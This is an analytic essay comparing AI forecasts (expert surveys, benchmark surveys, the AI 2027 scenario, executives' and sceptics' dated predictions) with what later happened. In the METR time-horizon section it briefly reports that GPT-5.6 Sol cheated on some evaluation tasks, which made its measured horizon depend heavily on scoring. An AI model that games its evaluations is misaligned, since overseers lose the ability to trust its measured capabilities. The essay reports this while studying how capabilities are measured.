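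Many of the panel's questions concern 2030 or 2040, and the ones about 2026 formally close at the end of December. The result for one 2026 question has already exceeded the median forecast. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early, and the institute announced that the 2026 question would resolve at that figure or higher.

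The experts' forecast was too low, but the gap of 19 percentage points is weaker evidence than the same gap would be on a test with a thousand problems. This set had only 15, as a reader pointed out under the institute's article. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, so together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they missed by about three.

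### The forecast of METR's time horizon

In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast a measure published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and times human experts on most of them. For each model, it then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon as the shorter length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

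In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The best figure when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then in restricted access, at 3 hours 6 minutes. Much of the progress that panellists expected by the end of the year had therefore happened by the time the survey closed.

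If METR's estimate is right, some laboratory may have met the experts' December forecast in March, before the survey opened, with a system that outsiders could not see. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on these measurements, cites a METR report on the month to mid-March 2026. METR put the best public models at about 1.5 hours and judged that companies' best internal models were probably at 3 to 4 hours.

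The panel also expected slower growth than the recent trend implied. Horizons had been doubling about every 129 days, and METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to 5.9 hours by the end of December. The experts forecast 3.4 hours, which implies a doubling time of about 216 days. Their median date for an 8-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If the trend continued, horizons would reach that length in early 2027.

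METR's newest results do not quite settle the question. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on 20 November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, but at 50% success. For the six recent models in Metavert's table, the 50% horizon is about four to ten times as long as the 80% horizon. Dividing 27 hours by those ratios gives an 80% horizon of 2.6 to 6.3 hours, and the middle ratio gives 4.7 hours.

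| 80% time horizon | Hours |
|---|---|
| Best result when the survey opened, April 2026 | 1.5 |
| Public's forecast for the end of 2026 | 3.0 |
| Experts' forecast | 3.4 |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, measured in May | 3.1 |
| Trend continued to the end of December | 5.9 |
| Public models in November, estimated from the 50% horizon | 2.6 to 6.3 |

Public models have therefore probably passed the experts' forecast a few weeks early, though a direct comparison would need an 80% figure from the same set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has also added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. METR had good reason to make the change, since it had warned in May that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its old set. But anyone resolving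 a question written about the old set now has to decide whether results on the new one count.

The uncertainty in each measurement is also larger than the differences between the groups' forecasts. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's 80% horizon runs from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. How METR scores cheating can change the result even more. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three measurements robust.

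### Forecasting something that has already happened

As in the time-horizon survey, forecasters in another study misjudged what AI could already do. For *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but testing showed that a model had already done it.

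A forecaster who has a good idea of how fast AI improves may still make this mistake and give a date that is years too late, because the starting point is out of date. Respondents to the 2022 expert survey made the same error about poker. Checking the best published result before forecasting would remove part of the error, but when a developer has not disclosed what its internal models can do, even a careful forecaster starts from an old figure.

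The old figure does less harm when the question is about public access. A forecaster who did not know about a laboratory's internal model in March would still have been right that the public could not use it then. The mistake would affect the forecast for later in the year, when the laboratory might release that model or a better one.

### Why the yes-rate depends on who writes the questions

On Metaculus, 27% of the developments in 41 questions happened by their deadlines. That figure is better understood as a fact about the questions people chose to write than as a base rate for AI milestones in general. If question writers were good at finding events with a 50% chance, about half their questions would resolve yes whether progress was fast or slow, because they would set harder thresholds when progress was fast.

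The author's choice of threshold matters just as much. Suppose ten benchmarks all have a record score of 60% today, and a year from now the records are 62, 65, 68, 70, 73, 76, 80, 84, 88 and 93%.

| Threshold in the question | Benchmarks that reach it | Share resolving yes |
|---|---|---|
| 65%, just above the record | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| 75% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 90%, far above the record | 1 of 10 | 10% |

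The technology is the same in each row, but the yes-rate would be 90% on a platform whose question writers prefer small steps and 10% on one whose writers prefer dramatic milestones. Someone who used either figure as the chance that AI milestones arrive on time would badly misjudge questions from the other platform.

Questions that ask for a number avoid part of this problem, because the question writer does not have to pick a threshold. This makes the benchmark results from the Open Philanthropy tournament more useful than the share of yes-or-no questions that resolved yes. They compare the crowd's whole range of expectations with what happened, and they depend little on which scores the question writer found interesting. The choice of benchmark can still bias them. People tend to write questions about well-known benchmarks, which laboratories also work hardest to improve on, so forecasts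 for obscure benchmarks may not be too low in the same way.

Questions about when an event will happen have the same problem as the Olympiad forecasts. By July 2021, only seven of Metaculus' 41 AI questions of this kind had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd expected. The crowd had also given five of the 41 events at least a 75% chance of happening by then, but only two had happened. Counting only resolved questions would overstate the evidence that the crowd expected events too late, because it would leave out the other three.

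A forecaster using these records for a new question should first check how far the threshold is from the current best result and how much time is left. For a benchmark score a year or more away, the tournament results suggest raising the crowd's forecast. For a question that gives an organisation eleven weeks to do a particular thing and publish it in a particular place, the 27% is the closer comparison. Questions that require a public release are more like the second kind.

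## One-year forecasts and scenarios graded at their deadlines

Year-end forecasts come due quickly, often while the tests they concern are still in use. For 2025, AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers about AI, ran a survey that asked people to predict scores on five benchmarks, so those results depend less on where a question writer sets a threshold. The survey had 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

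AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and the social network X, so they were not a cross-section of the field. According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in the 2023 expert survey did. Three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

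### The five benchmarks

RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, where the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real software projects, and Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking contests. OSWorld tests routine computer work, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check.

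| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result at the end of 2025 | Actual gain ÷ forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |

AI systems reached four of the five median forecasts by the deadline, missing only the one for SWE-bench Verified. On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by 10 percentage points on average, while the no-change forecast would have been off by 40.

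Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. Both figures are above the survey's median. Metaculus put the same questions to its users in its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, where ten forecasters had predicted 70.8%, so the correction moved the result from below their forecast to above it.

Two of the four successes were narrow. The margin on FrontierMath was two or three problems, and the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. With slightly worse luck, the count would have been two out of five. But Epoch AI thinks that newer models might have beaten the RE-Bench record if anyone had tested them.

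The survey's timing also helped make the FrontierMath median accurate. Shortly before Christmas 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. Roughly a third of the respondents had already answered, and their median was about 30 points too low. The median of those who answered later was about 10 points too high. These errors partly cancelled out in the combined median of 40%.

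### The misses on Cybench and SWE-bench

Few respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, but Epoch AI found two likely reasons the forecasts were too low. Some respondents said the tasks looked hard, and they did not extrapolate from existing trends. Others expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well on hacking tasks might attract unwelcome scrutiny.

An outdated starting point probably contributed to the error too. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have made their forecast 72% and halved the error.

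The survey may have given some respondents too high a starting point for SWE-bench Verified. It showed them a score of 71.7% for o3, but o3 had five attempts at each problem. Binksmith and colleagues did not count that result, because a working programmer can't check several answers against the hidden tests and submit the best. The top score they accepted in December 2024 was 62%.

Respondents also reasoned that laboratories work hard to improve on this benchmark and that scores often rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds both arguments sound and is puzzled that the result was not closer to 90%. The models it has tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so a higher score was still possible.

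### Public access to the record-setting models

The survey did not require a model to be publicly available. On RE-Bench, according to Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, any AI system counted if it had no unfair advantage over people and cost no more to run than paying a person for the same work. The 24% on FrontierMath came from o3, which the public could not use until OpenAI released it in April 2025.

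By the end of the year, though, models on sale had reached all four medians. Google's Gemini 3 Pro set the RE-Bench record. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 set the Cybench record by solving 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic ran. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* (2026) dates the release of Gemini 3 to 18 November and the release of Opus 4.5 to 24 November.

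The 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified and the original 66.3% on OSWorld match the scores Anthropic announced for Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which went on sale on 11 December, very probably set the FrontierMath record. Counting only generally available models would therefore still have given four out of five. Laboratories may have had stronger models that they had not tested publicly, so the results are a lower bound on what AI systems had technically achieved.

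All three releases came in the last seven weeks of the year. If the deadline had been 15 November, none of these scores would have counted, and the RE-Bench and FrontierMath medians would very likely have been missed.

### Risk levels, revenue and public concern

The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of the dangers posed by its own models. The company used four levels: low, medium, high and critical. The answers depend on what a model can do and on how OpenAI chooses to measure and report it.

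| Would OpenAI raise its rating? | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, from medium to high | 30% | yes |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | void |

The Brier score for the three resolved questions is 0.26, about what someone would get by always answering 50%. Without the question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, it would have been 0.14. OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025 and dropped persuasion from it. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare both the weapons question and the persuasion question ambiguous. The weapons question was still graded "yes" in the end, and Epoch AI judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard of meaningfully helping people with only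 basic training.

Respondents did worst on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on data from August 2024, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old data accounts for about 40% of the error, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest.

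But they overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but about 0.6% did.

Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it, compared with 58% for revenue. This suggests respondents had a reasonable sense of their uncertainty about benchmarks, though all the ranges for a given benchmark were tested against the same result.

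### AI 2027 and the pace of progress

A written scenario combines many dated predictions into one story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes how companies might automate AI research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, had graded the 2016 expert survey. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later, so a delay of a year or two would not show that their forecasts were wrong.

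In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. It estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At 50%, events would take twice as long as the scenario predicted.

OpenAI's market value, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, about two months later, but OpenAI took until October, about six months. Dividing two by six gives a pace of about 0.33. Lifland gave the project's own figure as 0.44 in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, so its calculation must differ in some details.

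Events can move at 65% of the pace a scenario predicts and still miss every deadline. Suppose a scenario predicts ten milestones, one at the end of each month. At 65% of that pace, the first arrives after about a month and a half and the tenth after more than 15 months. All ten are late, so the hit rate is zero, even though six of them have happened by the end of the tenth month.

The pace is more useful for shifting a scenario's dates. *AI 2027* places the AI-driven acceleration of research in 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. If the pace stays constant, dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, which is the range the project reported. The project expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would move the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

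### How grading choices change the pace

On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score the AI Futures Project counted was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or 19%. If the starting point is instead the 70% that Binksmith and colleagues reported in May, the gain was 4.5 of 15 points, or 30%.

Another review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, reported 80% for Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and called the prediction remarkably close. The AI Digest survey accepted no score above 80.9% all year, so the higher figures probably came from settings that gave the models extra attempts. The 85% prediction failed either way, by three points to more than ten depending on which scores are used.

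The overall figure of 65% also depends on how the project combined its 15 predictions, seven of which were about computing power. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%, while grouping them by subject first gave 58% to 66%. The project preferred the grouped figures because it considers computing power a less direct sign of what AI can do.

Its measure of how much AI speeds up AI research had a pace of only 17%. Kokotajlo explained in the comments on Second Thoughts that the team had since lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been at publication. The speed-up had grown about as fast as the scenario predicted, but from a lower level. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

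The project judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace. That verdict deserves less weight because the writers graded their own work and many of the statements were vague, such as the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable.

### Later gradings and earlier dates

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) reported that the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in what they graded, since they removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. They name public concern about AI as the scenario's biggest error. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this.

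The team's own forecasts moved later during 2025. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because of faster growth in METR's time horizons. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

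A larger revision came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration had been below 4% even in the version of their model with the fastest progress.

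All the team members now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Previously, even the team member with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

The revision does not show that the scenario was right, since 2027 is still ahead. It relies mainly on one estimate for one company, with a wide range of uncertainty, and it concerns what AI can do inside that company before any delay in public release.

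### The survey for 2026

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited answers until 25 January. The questions covered benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. One was about the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number, and another was about the doubling time of METR's time horizons.

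Cotra published her own forecasts for several of these measures that January. They are one person's medians, not the survey's, but she had forecast well the year before.

| Measure | End of 2025 | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | Evidence during 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR 50% time horizon | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | up to 27 hours in November |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | 161 in August |
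| FrontierMath, original three tiers | 40.7% | about 80% | traders gave 80% or more a 99% chance in June |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | about $60 billion in spring, without xAI |

Cotra's time-horizon forecast was too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explained that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she had forecast 24 in case growth had sped up. By early March she thought this was clearly too cautious. METR measured 27 hours on a partly new set of tasks, which is above her forecast but well within her range of 15 to about 40 hours.

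Cotra's median forecast implies that the time horizon would double about every five months. Slightly later, in March, traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* expected faster growth, with odds that implied a median doubling time of just under four months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index may turn out closer to Cotra's forecast. If it grows by 15 points a year, as the AI Futures Project assumed in August, it would end the year at about 167. That is just below her 169 and below the median of about 172 implied by the March odds in Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*. But METR found that progress has sped up, so 167 looks more like a low estimate.

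According to the June odds in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*, AI was almost certain to reach her FrontierMath forecast months before the deadline. Revenue was also ahead of her expectations. By spring, revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic alone was roughly double the previous December's total, while her forecast required 3.6-fold growth over the whole year.

Cotra also predicted that by the end of the year, AI probably could not write a paper from scratch for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. Five months before the deadline, she decided that this prediction had failed, but on closer inspection she found that this was less clear (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

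### How much five benchmarks can show

Four of the five benchmark results for 2025 landed above the median forecast made a year ahead. If each result had an even chance of landing above the median and the five were independent, four or more would do so 19% of the time. The results therefore don't show that the forecasts were too low overall, but they are only weak evidence that year-ahead benchmark forecasts are roughly right.

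The five results were not independent. Opus 4.5 alone accounts for the Cybench record and very probably the one on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI notes that scores on all five tests tend to rise together. A common formula for the number of independent cases that would carry the same information is

effective cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of results and ρ is the average correlation between them. If the correlation between forecast errors were 0.5, five benchmarks would count as 1.7 independent cases. At 0.8, they would count as 1.2. The true correlation is unknown.

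The respondents' unusual views seem to have had limited effect on their accuracy. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were about equally accurate. However, nearly everyone in the survey expected faster progress than other groups did. The more varied expert panel's late 2025 forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro proved too low within weeks, and forecasts made several years ahead have underestimated benchmark scores more consistently.

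The direction of Cotra's errors varied with the year. For 2025, she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath, where o3's score jumped a week after she answered. By the time she forecast 2026, she knew about those errors, and she set her time-horizon forecast above the long-run trend, but it was still too low.

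## Dated predictions by executives, analysts and sceptics

Unlike survey respondents, executives and commentators choose what to predict and how to word it, and few of them go back to check their predictions. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, is an exception. Since 2018, each edition has ended with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following year's edition grades every one. By the 2026 edition, the report had graded 69 predictions and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

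### Nineteen predictions about AI systems

The scorecard in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the wording of 69 predictions and the verdict on each. Most are about takeovers, laws, chip companies and investment, and 19 concern what AI systems can do, how large they are or who can use them.

| What was to happen | Predictions | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Hit rate |
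|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory or system achieves a research result | 13 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 69% |
| Somebody trains a model of a given size or on given data | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| The public gets a model or tool | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| All 19 | 19 | 14 | 1 | 4 | 74% |
| The other 50 | 50 | 19 | 12 | 19 | 38% |

The sorting involves some judgement. It leaves out chart songs, popular video games and drug trials, where success depends on audiences or patients as well as on the AI.

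The writers graded some of their own predictions generously. In 2021 they predicted that a small model would match the best accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the record-holder's parameters. They counted this as a hit based on a model that had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.53%, against the record-holder's 90.88%. They also predicted that a new kind of agent would surpass people in large and complex games, and counted this as a hit only because two systems made progress in that direction. Under the report's own rules, a prediction gets a partial hit if a system approaches the threshold but does not cross it. Regrading these two predictions lowers the hit rate for AI systems from 74% to 63%, still well above the rate for the other predictions.

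The writers point out that many of their predictions were of unlikely events, so 50% is the wrong standard. But they gave no probabilities, and it is hard to reconstruct how likely an event looked at the time. Even judgments made at the time may be unreliable. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a newsletter review of the 2025 edition, described most of its new predictions as matters of course, including one that AI agents would make more than 5% of a large retailer's sales. That prediction missed, and only two of the ten fully came true.

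Only three of the 19 predictions required public access, and none named a product and a release date. The 74% is therefore the rate at which anyone in the field did what was predicted within about a year. The predictions that missed often came true later. For example, the writers predicted in 2023 that a group would spend more than $1 billion on training one model, which had not happened a year later but has since.

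### Why a list of misses gives no base rate

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions by 30 people, made between 1950 and 2025. Musk made six of them. Because the list includes only failures, it can't be used to work out how often these people were right. Their success rate would be 27% if they made 60 checkable predictions in all, and 90% if they made 440.

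Even the number of misses depends on the counting rule. An earlier version by Keenable took one prediction per person and had 29.

Only two of the 44 predictions were too pessimistic, one by the roboticist Rodney Brooks about the deep-learning era ending by 2020 and one by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus about chess. This imbalance is also an unreliable guide to how forecasters err, because a bold prediction with a near deadline fails on a known day, while someone who says that a thing is "decades away" may never give a date that anyone can check. *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (Brooks, 2025) avoids selecting predictions by their outcome, because Brooks reviews all the dated predictions he made in 2018 every January.

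In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025 and found one correct, one partly correct and ten false. Nine of the ten false predictions overestimated AI progress. Taylor notes a selection effect, since people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect striking progress.

### Eight statements under the same rules

The verdicts below use the speaker's own wording and deadline, so a prediction that comes true after its deadline still counts as a miss. This section excludes statements that something "may" or "could" happen, whether from optimists or sceptics, because no outcome would contradict them. The eight predictions are well-known statements, not a representative sample, so their hit rate does not show how accurate such predictions are in general.

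| Speaker | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | end of 2025 | miss | no agreed date |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | miss | probably true by lines of code in March 2026 |
| Julian Schrittwieser, 2025 | models work alone for eight hours | mid-2026 | hit at 50% success | |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | no artificial general intelligence | end of 2025 | hit | |
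| Gary Marcus, 2025 | no system does more than four of ten tasks | end of 2025 | hit | |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | xAI releases Grok-3 | December 2024 | miss | February 2025 |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | xAI releases Grok 5 | March 2026 | miss | unreleased on 7 December 2026 |
| Sam Altman, 2025 | OpenAI has an automated research intern | September 2026 | hit by OpenAI's own measurements | |

The first five concern the whole field, and the last three concern the speaker's own company.

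### Musk, Amodei and Schrittwieser on the field

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). The words "guess" and "probably" make this something like a median forecast, so one miss is weak evidence about Musk's judgement. The prediction is also hard to grade, because a system can beat every human at one task and fail at another that a child finds easy. Taylor called it mostly false for that reason. Musk later said that superintelligence would come in 2025 or, failing that, in 2026 "for sure", so a miss would be harder to attribute to bad luck.

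In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he expected a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months of 10 March 2025. He said that AI "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, but many retellings dropped the "may". He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the design decisions.

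When the six months ended, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, how much code AI was writing, and got estimates of about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of code that reaches production. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but both estimates are far below the predicted 90%. Amodei said that autumn that the prediction had come true within Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to many of its teams.

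The figure rose quickly afterwards. By January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding tool had written no code by hand for more than two months, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). A year after the interview, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI might well be writing at least 90% of new lines of code. It described the prediction as too simple rather than wrong, because much of this code was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

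AI's share of code can overstate how much of a programmer's work it has replaced. Suppose a programmer who used to write 1,000 lines a month now writes 500, and AI writes another 4,500, mostly small scripts and tests. AI's share is 90%, but it has replaced only half of the programmer's old output. The share also depends on how many people adopt the tools, so it is a poor measure of either capability or public access.

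Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for eight hours by mid-2026. The longest 50% time horizon METR had measured by then exceeded eight hours, but its longest 80% horizon in May was only about three hours. The prediction did not specify a success rate, so whether it came true depends on which rate a grader uses.

### Marcus and the value of predicting no change

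Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, published *25 AI Predictions for 2025* around New Year 2025. He sorted the predictions by confidence and put 17 in the top group. A year later he counted 16 of those 17 as correct, whereas all three of Musk's predictions in the table missed.

Nearly all of the 17 were predictions that something would continue or would not happen yet: hallucinations and reasoning errors would persist, copyright lawsuits would go on, few radiologists would lose their jobs to AI, and driverless cars would stay confined to a modest number of cities. A forecast of no change would have scored almost as well. Many of the predictions also lack a threshold. For example, a grader could say that unreliability continued to "haunt" AI unless it became perfect.

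These predictions still had substance. Musk had predicted the opposite of the first, and Marcus offered to bet on it, an offer that an investor raised to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). The prediction about ten tasks included a number, and Taylor graded it correct, finding that AI could perhaps do one of the ten. Marcus did less well when he expected a change. He thought the valuations of large AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion. Under the rule about hedged statements, this does not count as a miss, and neither does Amodei's prediction with "may".

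In one of the 17 predictions, Marcus said that OpenAI would continue to show products months or even years before they were widely available. He cited Sora, a video generator that OpenAI previewed in February 2024 and released with restrictions that December. His prediction came true in July 2025, when OpenAI announced its Olympiad model before making it widely available.

Products can also arrive on time but do less than predicted. In early 2025 Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, expected AI agents to start a revolution in digital labour. OpenAI released an agent that year, but in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* Newport describes it spending fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a menu on a property website.

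### The bet with Brundage

The ten tasks come from a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film and writing legal briefs without invented cases to making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

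Three of the ten tasks require work at the highest human level: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and the Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brundage wins only if AI manages at least eight tasks, so he needs at least one of these three even if it manages the other seven. Judges with broad discretion will decide what counts as Pulitzer-calibre.

The bet does not require systems to be publicly available. Judges are to decide whether a task is technically feasible at modest cost, even if no system has attempted it. The guide for modest cost is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. This standard resembles "feasible" in the 2016 expert survey and will be as hard to grade.

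If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice; if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Someone taking Brundage's side only for the money would need to be at least 91% sure of winning. But both men promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the bet only determines who picks the charity. Early forecasts in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%.

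### Promises about a company's own products

A chief executive knows more about the company's next model than outsiders do and has some control over its release. But only that company can release the model, while any laboratory can reach a milestone for the field. If five laboratories each had an independent 40% chance of reaching a benchmark score by December, the chance that at least one would do so would be 92%. Real laboratories' results are correlated, so the chance would be lower than 92% but still higher than 40%.

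Musk's Grok models have slipped past their target dates, Grok 5 by much more than Grok-3. In September 2024 Musk hoped to release Grok-3 by December, according to Fortune (2024). The analyst Alan Thompson's release history dates it to 19 February 2025, 50 days after the end of December.

| When xAI or Musk gave the date | Target for Grok 5 |
|---|---|
| during 2025 | end of 2025 |
| late 2025 | first quarter of 2026 |
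| summer 2026 | before the end of 2026 |
| 10 November 2026 | perhaps two or three more months |

The first target comes from R&D World and the third from CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models. The other two come from *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In the roughly nine months between late 2025 and the following summer, the target moved back by about as long, so the release came no closer.

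Shorter-term promises also slipped. In June 2026 Musk said that new models trained from scratch would appear every month for the rest of the year, according to Prokerala's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). Grok 4.5 came out within two weeks, on 8 July. But Schock (2026) reports in *Grok 4.8* that Musk said in mid-November that Grok 4.8 needed one or two more weeks of polishing, and that by 6 December it had still not been released to the public.

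None of this need delay a capability milestone. While Grok 5 was late, the public got Grok 4.5 and stronger models from rival companies.

OpenAI also set a deadline for a goal that did not involve a release. In autumn 2025 Altman announced the goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and warned that the company might "totally fail", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal. It defined the intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

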